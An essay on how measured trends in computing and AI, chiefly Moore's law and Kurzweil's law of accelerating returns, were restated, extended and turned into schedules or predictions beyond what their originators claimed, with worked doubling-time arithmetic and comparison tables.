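# How measured trends in computing and AI become predictions their authors did not make

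## From a measured trend to a prediction: the terms and the arithmetic

A trend claim is a statement that a measured quantity has changed at a regular rate. The best known in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had risen at "roughly a factor of two per year", and he expected about that rate to last at least ten years. The US Commerce Department wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998) that computing power "has been doubling every 18 months for the past 30 years", with a footnote to an Intel page on Moore's law. The department's claim was about computing power rather than components per chip, and it gave a doubling time that Moore denied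 ever having stated.

Something similar has happened to other trends in computing and AI. Engineers and researchers measured the growth of internet traffic, the amount of arithmetic used to train AI models, the errors of language models and the length of the tasks that AI models can finish. They published their numbers with qualifications, meaning limits on their own claims, such as a margin of error or a span of years. Advocates, investors and officials then repeated the numbers, often without the qualifications. The originator, the person or group that first published a claim, was not always more cautious than the people who repeated it. Some originators were advocates themselves, and some trends moved faster or lasted longer than their originators expected.

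### From data to prediction

A data series is a set of dated measurements. Moore had five measurements, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. A fitted curve is a formula that passes close to the measurements and, like the series, describes only the past. Moore's curve was a line that rose by one doubling a year.

Extrapolation extends the curve beyond the data. Moore was confident about his short-term extrapolation, called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", and limited the forecast to chips at the point of lowest cost per component. He predicted 65,000 components in 1975, which is about what one component in 1959 becomes after 16 doublings (65,536).

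Even a fitted curve and its caption can disagree. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, pointed to a *Physics Today* chart of Intel processors whose line doubled about every 26 months. The caption gave a factor of four every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Over the chart's span of roughly 25 years, the line implies growth of about 3,000-fold and the caption about 100,000-fold.

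The word "law" suggests necessity. A law of physics holds wherever its conditions hold, and a physicist can usually list those conditions. By contrast, Jordan (1963), discussing Karl Popper's philosophy of science in *Philosophy and Ideology*, explained that we may know some of the conditions on which a trend depends but can never be certain that we have considered them all, so we cannot say how long it will last. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017), an article in the publications list of Sandia National Laboratories, argues that Moore's law is a fluid idea whose definition changes over time, and that it therefore cannot "end". If so, it also cannot fail a test. The neural scaling laws of AI research are fitted formulas too, but they are power laws, in which a model's error falls as a fixed power of its size, data or training compute.

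An unconditional prediction gives a future rate or value without a margin of error, a time limit or conditions. ITIF (2013), a technology policy think tank in Washington, described Moore's law as a 1960s prediction "that computing power would double every two years". That wording leaves out when the forecast was due to expire and what it depended on.

### Doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate always takes the same time to double. If that doubling time is d, then over a time t the quantity multiplies by

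2^(t/d)

with t and d in the same unit. For a doubling time of 24 months, one year is half a doubling, and 2^(1/2) is about 1.4.

The doubling times below all come from well-known trend claims. Moore gave 12 months in 1965 and 24 months in 1975. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave seven months in 2025 for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave 3.4 months for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The Commerce Department gave 100 days for internet traffic in *The Emerging Digital Economy*.

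| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 18 months | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 380-fold |
| 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |
| 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 310,000-fold |

The effect of a small error in d grows with the number of doublings. Suppose a researcher reports a doubling time of seven months, but the true value could be anywhere from six to eight. Growth over five years is about 380-fold at seven months, 1,000-fold at six and 180-fold at eight. At faster rates, even rounding matters. OpenAI also described its trend as "roughly a factor of 10 each year", which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 3.4. Over five years, that gives 100,000-fold growth, less than half the figure in the table.

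Over long periods, differences in doubling time also lead to large gaps between slow trends. Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, calculated that one-year and three-year doubling times give results that differ by a factor of about 100 million after four decades, the lifetime people often claimed for Moore's law.

The formula can also be rearranged to find a doubling time from two values. The doubling time is the time between them divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The Commerce Department wrote that personal computers in 1998 ran at more than 400 million instructions per second and expected 100,000 million by 2012 "at the current pace of development", citing an article by Moore in a footnote. That is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings in 14 years, which gives a doubling time of about 21 months. The same chapter gave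 18 months as the historical doubling time, which would have produced a 2012 figure of about 260,000 million.

The choice of baseline can change a comparison even when the measurement stays the same. OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and that Moore's law, with a two-year doubling time, would have given only 7-fold growth. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves an earlier wording of OpenAI's post, which used an 18-month doubling time and got 12-fold growth. Both versions gave 300,000-fold growth for AI compute, but the change in doubling time raised the ratio of that growth to Moore's law growth by about 70 percent.

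### What a straight line on a logarithmic chart shows

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. If a quantity starts at N and has a doubling time of d, its base-2 logarithm after a time t is log₂N + t/d. Plotted against t, this is a straight line with slope 1/d, so steady exponential growth looks straight, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

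A logarithmic axis makes early data visible. A quantity that starts at 1 in 1959 and doubles every year reaches 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. On a chart of the whole period, the 1965 value sits about a thousandth of the way up an ordinary axis and six sixteenths of the way up a logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis also makes errors harder to see. OpenAI aimed to get its compute estimates right within a factor of two or three, and on a chart that covers 300,000-fold growth, a factor of two takes up about 5 percent of the height.

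A trend can look straight on a chart even when it is close to its end, and the line doesn't show when that end will come. Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off under a ceiling. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the fraction by which the curve has fallen below the matching exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the shortfall is 1 percent, which no chart would show. At half the ceiling, the curve has only one doubling left and is at half the exponential's value. That factor of two is within the margin OpenAI allowed for a single estimate. A series of several points would show the bend sooner, but only after it had begun.

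Evidence about when a trend will stop therefore has to come from outside the chart, from budgets, physics or engineering. OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run and that physics would limit their efficiency. It thought the trend could continue for several more years, but cautioned that past trends alone were not enough to predict how long.

### Four changes

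As people repeat a trend claim, they can change the quantity, the range or period, the certainty, and the role that the claim plays.

A change in the quantity being measured is the easiest change to miss, because the numbers often stay the same. Tuomi traced the steps for Moore's law. Moving from components on a chip to processing power adds time and function, since a chip with more parts does not process information faster strictly in proportion. Moving to computing power adds the rest of the machine and its software, and moving to the price of computing power adds the market. *Be Absolute For Death*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the last version, in which every 18 months the same money buys a computer twice as powerful, or the same computer costs half as much. The same kind of change happens easily with a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what one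 wants to know. OpenAI chose training compute because it was "unusually quantifiable" and measured one input to AI progress. Anyone who cites the compute curve as the growth of AI's abilities is treating that input as the result.

The range or period changes when somebody applies a ten-year forecast to thirty years, applies a rate from one set of products to a whole industry, or replaces 12 months with 18. Certainty changes when somebody drops "a bit more uncertain" and replaces "can be expected to" with "will". These two changes often occur together because the time limit and the doubt are usually in the same sentence.

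In a change of role, a statement's wording stays the same but people use it differently. According to the Computer History Museum's page *2015*, Moore meant his forecast to encourage customers to use the newest chips in their designs, and semiconductor companies came to treat it as a benchmark they had to meet. Lawmakers can also turn a measured quantity into a rule, as when a statute applies to every AI model above a set amount of training compute.

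Once a trend has become a target, its later course is no longer independent evidence that the original claim was right. The usual name for this problem comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of the situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false idea come true. The prophet can then cite the outcome as proof of having been right, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". By contrast, predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted event.

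Trend claims fit a looser sense of "self-fulfilling prophecy", a prediction that comes true partly because people act on it. The prediction need not have been false at the start, and usually nobody can tell what would have happened without it. Moore used the phrase about his own law in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American. The interviewer suggested that the smooth line on semi-logarithmic paper hid many engineering struggles. Moore agreed, adding that companies put in the effort because they knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive.

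None of these changes makes the later claim false. Tuomi criticized misquotations of Moore severely but allowed that any of the restated versions might still be empirically valid. Whether they were depends on the measure. Tuomi's 2002 review concluded that the common versions had not held, but Our World in Data reports that the computational capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009, which matches the popular 18-month figure. The accuracy of a quotation doesn't determine whether the forecast comes true, so the two need separate checks.

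The second check needs a real measurement. ITIF supported its version of Moore's law by stating that computing power was over 1.1 million times faster in 2013 than 40 years before. At one doubling every two years, 40 years gives 20 doublings, or a factor of 1,048,576. ITIF's figure is so close to this that it may have come from the formula rather than from a measurement.

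## Moore's law: a ten-year cost forecast that became an industry schedule

An integrated circuit, or chip, carries many electronic components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. In 1965 hardly anyone but the US military could afford chips. Gordon Moore worked for Fairchild, a chip maker, and wanted customers to see chips as the future way to build cheap electronics. In a public conversation transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), he recalled the sceptics' arithmetic. If one transistor in five works, a circuit of eight transistors should work with a probability of 0.2^8, or about once in 390,000 attempts. That calculation assumes that transistors fail independently. Moore answered in his 1965 article that manufacturers already got about the same share of working chips as of working single transistors.

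### The cost curve and the forecast

Making and packaging a small chip costs about the same whether it has ten components or twenty, so at first, adding components lowers the cost of each one. More components also mean more chances for a flaw, and one flaw can ruin the whole chip. Past a certain number of components, the cost of the ruined chips outweighs the saving, and the cost per component rises. Moore put the number with the lowest cost per component in 1965 at 50.

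A simple model, which is not Moore's own, shows how that lowest point moves. Let F be the cost of making one chip, n the number of components on it, and e^(−n/m) the share of chips that work, where m grows as the factory gets cleaner. The cost per component on a working chip is then

F × e^(n/m) / n

and it is lowest when n equals m. A chip with half as many components costs 21 percent more per component, and a chip with twice as many costs 36 percent more. If engineers halve the rate of flaws, m doubles. The cheapest chip then has twice as many components, and each component costs half as much.

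Moore wrote that by 1970 the lowest point on the cost curve might be at about 1,000 components, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, if manufacturers could make such circuits in moderate quantities. He connected the lowest points of past years, found that the number of components had doubled yearly, and extended the trend to 1975. In the 2005 conversation he described this as taking a forthcoming chip with about 60 components and doubling the number ten times. Starting from 64 gives the article's figure of about 65,000.

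Tom Halfhill, writing in Microprocessor Report (2004), started from 50 components instead, got 1,600 for 1970 and 51,200 for 1975, and complained that Moore's numbers did not add up. The different starting point explains the 1975 gap but not the 1970 one, because yearly doubling from the higher starting point gives about 2,000 components for 1970, and Moore forecast half that. Moore was not aiming at precision, and said in 2005 that he "never had any idea it was going to be at all precise".

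Moore had only mild doubts about the later years. He expected the rate "to continue, if not to increase" over the short term and saw no reason to expect much change in it within the first decade. He added, under the heading "Day of Reckoning", that it might be cheaper to build large systems from small circuits in separate packages. He also wrote that smaller components could run faster for the same power per unit of area, but the doubling he forecast did not include speed.

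According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), Moore's article began as an internal Fairchild document, *The Future of Integrated Electronics*. It was meant to win over customers, so Dave House, a former Intel manager who hosted the 2005 conversation, joked that Moore had written his law "for marketing reasons".

### The 1975 revision

The forecast came close, as Moore later counted nine doublings in the ten years for which he had predicted ten. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), a conference paper from his time at Intel, he broke the growth down by source. Doubling every year since the first planar transistor of 1959 implied growth of about 65,000-fold. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely. Together these made 640-fold growth, leaving a factor of about 100 that Moore credited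 to clever design, chiefly the removal of idle space between components.

Of the 16 doublings, larger chip area had supplied 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6. Moore thought cleverness was nearly exhausted, because his most complex example, a charge-coupled device (CCD), was a memory chip whose cells already sat side by side with almost no wasted space. He expected only one more factor of four from cleverness. Area and line width could keep improving as before, but without the same contribution from cleverness, growth would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

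Moore's factors imply a slightly faster pace than that. Area and line width had together accounted for about 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. In 2005 he said the actual pace since 1975 had been closer to 21 months than to 24.

Moore's revised forecast relied partly on CCD memories, which failed in the market because traces of radioactivity in the packaging material corrupted the stored data. Without them, growth in components per chip slowed almost at once instead of over five years, so real chips had fewer components than Moore predicted, even though his new rate was about right. Ethan Mollick examines the episode in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006).

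Moore also changed the quantity he plotted in the 1975 paper. The 1965 points represented chips with the lowest cost per component, whereas the 1975 graph showed the component counts of the most complex chips. Moore had therefore already dropped the link between component counts and cost in his own graph, although Halfhill blamed later writers for doing so.

### The name and the eighteen months

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a friend of Moore's, named the law. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* puts this in the early 1970s, while Moore's own recollection, as Mollick reports it, implies 1975 or 1976. Moore told an audience in 2015 that the name "was embarrassing," according to *Intel celebrates Moore's Law… with Gordon Moore* (Lashinsky, 2015), and for the first 20 years he could not bring himself to say it.

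Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, brought the law to a wider public in 1977 with articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. He reused Moore's 1975 graph, which Moore had described as a count for "complex integrated circuits", but labeled it "circuit complexity". Mollick noticed that the graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it had been hard to find products from those years that came near the possible limit. Chips from those years existed, but they would have fallen below the line.

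Noyce's label made it easy for readers to believe that the whole industry had followed the line for almost 20 years. Mollick conceded that the evidence for Noyce's influence on the popular version is circumstantial, though one industry analyst wrote in 1981 that many people had copied and quoted the graphs.

The 18-month figure came from Intel's marketing. House explained in 2005 that doubling the transistors every two years was "not very useful in selling microprocessors", but the extra transistors let processor performance double about every 18 months, so Intel used that number. Customers then repeated it as a statement about transistors. Moore, who had told Scientific American "I never said 18 months", agreed on stage that House deserved the credit. House said he had always presented the figure as a corollary of the law.

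Before this explanation appeared in print, people guessed at the origin of the 18-month figure. Halfhill supposed that somebody had split the difference between 12 and 24 months. Mollick asked other writers on the subject, and none could trace the figure to a source. Semiconductor Engineering dates House's remark to around 1975, but House tied it especially to a later rivalry between two styles of processor design.

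Halfhill also calculated how far apart the three versions drift. He started from 50 transistors in 1965 and compared the results with Intel's processors of 2004:

| Version | Transistors on a chip in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| Doubling every 18 months | 3.3 billion |
| Doubling every 24 months | 37 million |
| Actual Intel processors | 125 million to 592 million |

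Real chips correspond to a doubling every 20 to 22 months, which agrees with Moore's estimate. Projections from a 24-month doubling, which Halfhill called "just about right", are too low by a factor of 3 to 16.

House's corollary soon displaced the original in the press. eWeek's report on an Intel event where Moore was the guest, *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, gives the law as a doubling of processing power every 18 months. SiliconANGLE's *No more Moore's Law, but innovation will continue* (2016) attributes to Moore a yearly doubling of processing power. Halfhill found people applying the law to clock speed, power consumption, disk capacity, digital camera resolution and the business fortunes of the software company Netscape. Ray Kurzweil extended it to predict human-level machines, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared the falling price of AI to Moore's law.

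Moore took most of this lightly, saying he was happy to take credit for all of it. Asked in 2005 whether futurists were right to extend his observation to genetics and robotics, he declined to comment because "I haven't made the plots myself." In the 1970s, when manufacturers made chips on silicon discs three inches across, he made a slide showing 57-inch discs in the year 2000 to make fun of extrapolation (Fortune, 2007). The discs grew to 12 inches, which was still far larger than he had expected.

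### Mollick's test against real chips

Mollick tested the law on DRAM memory chips, because their regular design makes successive generations easy to compare. He plotted the density, in transistors per square millimetre, of 43 chips from five generations introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. An exponential curve with growth of 31 percent a year and a doubling time of about 26 months accounted for 76 percent of the variation. (The two figures agree if 31 percent is a continuously compounded rate, since doubling in 26 months means growing by about 38 percent over a full year.) This doubling time is longer than Moore's 21 months, but Mollick's measure leaves out the growth in chip area, which also adds transistors.

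In the same paper, Mollick found that microprocessor performance, measured in millions of instructions per second, grew about 30 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of more than two years. On that evidence, House's 18-month doubling time was also too short. Our World in Data reports a doubling time of 1.5 years for personal computers from 1975 to 2009, but that figure uses a different measure of computing capacity, so anyone who wants to check the performance version of Moore's law has to choose a measure first.

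Mollick concluded that Moore's law was never a single law. The 1965 version described 1959 to about 1966, the 1975 version described roughly 1968 to 1976, and a third version has described the industry since the late 1970s. Mollick found the third version's accuracy unsurprising, because engineers had already seen the actual rate when people attached the name to it. Moore kept the law credible by presenting the 1975 change as a forecast instead of a correction.

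The argument is strongest for the early years, although Mollick could not find transistor counts for the chips missing from 1965 to 1968 and relied on Moore's remark about them. It explains less about the later period, because labeling a trend afterwards does not keep it steady for the next two decades. Mollick looked to competition to explain why it stayed steady.

### From curve to schedule

By Moore's account, nobody used the curve as a plan at first. He told Mollick that he doubted anyone had paid attention to the 1975 forecast. In *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology* (Schlender, 2002), he said that living up to the law had not been Intel's driving force in the beginning. Andy Grove, who had been at Intel from the start, added that "we just took it for granted". Moore said the deliberate push came only with the last few generations of technology before the interview.

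Between 1976 and 1979, Japan's trade ministry brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid about 40 percent of its cost. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit memory chips, most American firms tried to include innovations meant for the following generation, ran into trouble and were late to market. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs and started selling almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three quarters of the world market for DRAM.

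Mollick argued that in earlier years an American delay would have postponed the whole generation. Now a firm lost its customers if it moved too slowly or tried to move too fast. Moore thought his curve had helped the newcomers. Once they saw memory sizes quadrupling each time, he told Scientific American, they could multiply by four "as well as any of us".

In symposium proceedings published by the National Academies, Moore recalled that Japanese plants were turning out two to three times as many wafers per unit of time as American plants with the same equipment. American chip makers responded by forming SEMATECH, a research consortium that turned away the Japanese producer NEC in 1988. According to a National Academies account, SEMATECH refocused its research in 1992 under William Spencer, Noyce's successor as its head, as its attention shifted to equipment and materials suppliers.

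The same year, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, held a workshop to write a technology roadmap. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes the method. The participants agreed on common performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a shared path for research. The national roadmap later became an international one. Intel's people were prominent in both, and Paolo Gargini, who chaired the international roadmap, was also Intel's director of technology strategy. According to the historical article *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates set up the roadmaps because Intel could keep pace with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time.

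A roadmap is most useful to those suppliers. A chip maker cannot print finer lines until the printing machines, chemicals and inspection tools are ready. A supplier that finishes years early has nobody to sell to, and one that finishes late holds up everyone else. A common date lets them all invest at the same time. In a talk reported by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Gargini said that with 15 years' notice an industry can get a lot done, beginning with a decade of academic and laboratory research.

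The companies also tried to beat the roadmap's dates, as Moore observed in 1997. Chip generations that used to take three years came to take two, and in 2002 he told Schlender he was amazed that the industry had sped up by a third even though the work was getting harder. The trade body, SIA, also used the law in its publicity. Its annual report *2020 Is Closer Than You Think* (2005) included a chapter on Moore's law and the "new economy", and called the impact of 40 years of progress "impossible to overstate".

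The roadmap ended a decade later. SIA (2020) stated that it had left the international effort after the 2013 edition. MacSurfer reported that the roadmap group decided in 2014 that the next edition would no longer be based on Moore's law. The last edition forecast that shrinking transistors would stop being economical after 2021, and MIT Technology Review read this as an admission that the law was "grinding to a halt". Intel had meanwhile postponed its next generation from 2016 to late 2017. Gargini went on to chair the group's successor, which writes roadmaps for devices and whole systems.

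### Would the curve have happened anyway?

Many engineers and executives believed the law came true because people worked to make it true. Mead said in 2005 that without a belief in the future "you won't put in those extra hours", and the problems stay unsolved. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, told *Fortune* in 2002 that everybody at the company accepted the law as a fundamental expectation. Mollick's account of competition in memory chips, in which no company could safely fall behind the pace, supports a version of this view.

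In 1997 Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy. But in 2005, asked what the industry would have done without it, he said that "a lot of these things would have happened anyhow" and that somebody else would have plotted the curves. He explained that each new generation of technology makes components cheaper, so a company one generation behind has higher costs as well as slower products. Every company therefore has a reason to move to the next generation as soon as it can, whether or not anyone has plotted the trend.

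Historians and participants disagree about Moore's intentions. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* presents the law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat rivals. Moore denied having issued a challenge and said he was only trying to change customers' minds. He said this 40 years later, but the 1965 text is consistent with his account because it addresses potential chip buyers and sets no target for anyone.

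The timing counts against the strongest form of the claim that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Growth was fastest between 1959 and 1975, when the law had no public reputation and no roadmap existed. Doubling later slowed to every two years for an engineering reason that Moore had identified in advance. Density also does not seem to have followed a smooth schedule. *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a journal article, which reports that the density of Intel processors from 1959 to 2013 was consistent with two successive S-curves. That pattern fits waves of new technology better than a steady target.

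The faster pace of the 1990s is the best evidence that the schedule sped up progress. It followed the roadmaps, and Moore linked it to companies' recognition that they had to stay on the curve, though competition and demand could also have produced it. The schedule probably helped suppliers to be ready at the same time, which shortened the interval between generations. It could not have done so without falling costs, and it did not keep the industry on time once the engineering became too difficult, as Intel's delay showed.

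### Heat, atoms and the present dispute

Moore never expected the curve to last. In 1997 he noted that materials are made of atoms and said the industry might "run out of gas". In 2003 he gave a conference talk titled *No Exponential Is Forever: but "Forever" Can Be Delayed!* In 2005 he noted that the insulating layer in the most advanced transistors was only about three molecules thick. He usually said he could see only two or three generations ahead and that the barrier kept receding. According to Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink*, he said in 2006 that the law would end in the 2020s.

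The popular version of Moore's law, about speed, failed first. It depended on a second regularity, Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k and lower the voltage by the same factor, C falls by k and V² by k², while f can rise by k. The power and area of each transistor then both fall by k², so a chip of the same size can run faster without getting hotter.

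Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage V, the fall in C and the rise in f cancelled out, so each transistor used as much power as before in an area k² times smaller. A generation that doubled density then also doubled the heat from each square millimetre. Moore told the 2005 audience about an Intel engineer whose plot of this trend passed the power density of a nuclear reactor and was heading for that of the sun's surface. The blog The Shape of Code dates the end of both rising clock frequencies and Dennard scaling to 2007.

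Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, though software often makes poor use of them. Transistor counts kept growing. Halfhill had already pointed out in 2004 that people who took stalled clock speeds for the end of Moore's law were mistaken, because the law Moore wrote was not about clock speed.

The same confusion affects the current argument between chip makers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared the law dead in 2022, and Intel's chief executive said the opposite a few days later. Both had a commercial interest, since Nvidia was charging more for its graphics chips and Intel's business depended on making transistors smaller. Wilson (2026), in *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang*, repeated the remark in August 2026 in an article about whether graphics cards will ever be affordable again, which makes it a claim about price.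 Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as transistors per chip doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Doubling the transistors at a much higher price would meet only the first half of that definition.

The roadmap's forecast that shrinking transistors would stop being economical after 2021 also looks wrong. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the industry, published a plan in 2026 that lists new generations up to 2038. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes the plan as redefining Moore's law, with more weight on the size of the cells that make up a chip's logic. According to The Shape of Code, the nanometre figures used to name generations have had no connection to the size of any part of the transistor since around 2014. In June 2026, IBM unveiled a prototype that doubles transistor density with a design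 it calls a nanostack.

Whether the two-year doubling has held depends partly on which chips one counts. Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) wrote in *What is Moore's Law?* that it had held for more than half a century. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026), a researcher on the energy use of computing, concluded that the law "is definitely slowing". Using a new database built with colleagues at MIT, he took the geometric mean of the transistor counts of central processors for each year from 1975 to 2025, fitted a line, and compared it with a doubling every two years. This average can fall behind while the largest chips keep pace. His graph also leaves out the graphics chips that Nvidia sells, although the database includes them.

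## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns: chip trends extended to all of history

Moore's curve showed the number of components on a chip. A forecaster who wants to predict a date for human-level AI from such a curve also has to estimate how much computing a brain does and explain where the software will come from. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early estimates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then extended the curve back to the origin of life and forward to the end of the 21st century.

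### Moravec's brain estimates

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. By his account, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's work takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so doing its work would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

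The step from retina to brain is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that programs for language or planning can be as efficient as programs for vision. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no separate measurement of that share, so the match would also have fitted almost any larger estimate.

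In the late 1990s computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months. Moravec concluded that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He expected AI to follow, because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware. He also wrote that his estimates "depend on analogy and extrapolation".

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec listed the changes to his own predictions. In the early 1970s he had estimated the brain at 10^12 operations per second, which an Apollo-scale effort might supply in about ten years. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He scaled up from the retina by number of neurons in the 1980s and got 10^13, then by volume in the 1990s and got 10^14. The target date moved from the 1980s to about 2030. Part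 of the delay was due to money, since AI researchers worked with roughly 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used estimates of the brain's processing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every 24 months, added that the circuits also run twice as fast, and predicted that the law would end by 2019. He then replaced transistor counts with computing speed per $1,000 in constant dollars and plotted 49 machines, from the tabulators of the 1890 US census to personal computers. On this chart, Moore's law is the fifth "paradigm" (his word for a method of solving a problem), after electromechanical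 calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

The points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic axis but curved upward. Kurzweil found a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula for calculations per second per $1,000:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Its doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and about seven months in 2059. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

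Kurzweil then argued that the growth would continue after chips reached their limits. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, and engineers switch to another when it nears its limit. He counted at least four such switches and expected three-dimensional circuits to be next. The past switches are in his data, but his claim that a replacement will always be ready in time generalises from four cases.

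Kurzweil offered a small model to explain the acceleration. In it, computing power is proportional to knowledge W about building computers, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = kW, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W, and its solution is a true double exponential. However, the result Kurzweil printed simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. This error does not affect his dates, which come from the fitted formula, but he also measured none of the model's constants.

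Kurzweil extended the chip trends to all of history by analogy. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. He concluded that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the year-2000 rate. He picked the events himself, and progress in this sense has no unit.

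To estimate the brain's computing power, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil's formula then predicts that the computing power of one human brain will cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and that the power of all human brains will cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. If growth had continued at its 2000 rate, the first date would be about 2028 and the last about 2088, so the assumed acceleration mainly affects the later dates.

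Kurzweil calculated that an error of a factor of a billion in his brain estimate would delay the result by only about 24 years. But he conceded that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come from several sources, of which the "most compelling" was copying the brain's design. He predicted that robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside by about 2030. For copying the brain, he had trends in scanner resolution and device size, but no trend in how well anyone understood it.

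In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function's value goes to infinity. Kurzweil used the word for technological change so fast that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history", although he acknowledged that growth rates would stay finite. Intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, and people would merge with them. The 2001 essay gives no year for the singularity itself. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's later predictions that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that the singularity will come by 2045.

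He also applied the law to the stock market. He wrote that the growth of the 1990s was not a bubble and that if investors understood exponential growth, share prices should triple, adding $40 trillion. He expected a "strong continuing updraft for the market" over the next several years. US share prices fell until October 2002.

### Other measurements of the cost of computing

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled 253 devices, starting from pencil-and-paper arithmetic, and estimated what a standard computation cost on each. He used Moravec's formula for computing power for some machines, so his work is not wholly separate from Moravec's. He gave growth as logarithmic rates, and dividing 0.693 by the rate gives the doubling time.

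| Period | Nordhaus: yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Doubling time of computing per dollar | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula, mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940s | about 3% | about 23 years | 3.2 years (1920) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months | 18 months |
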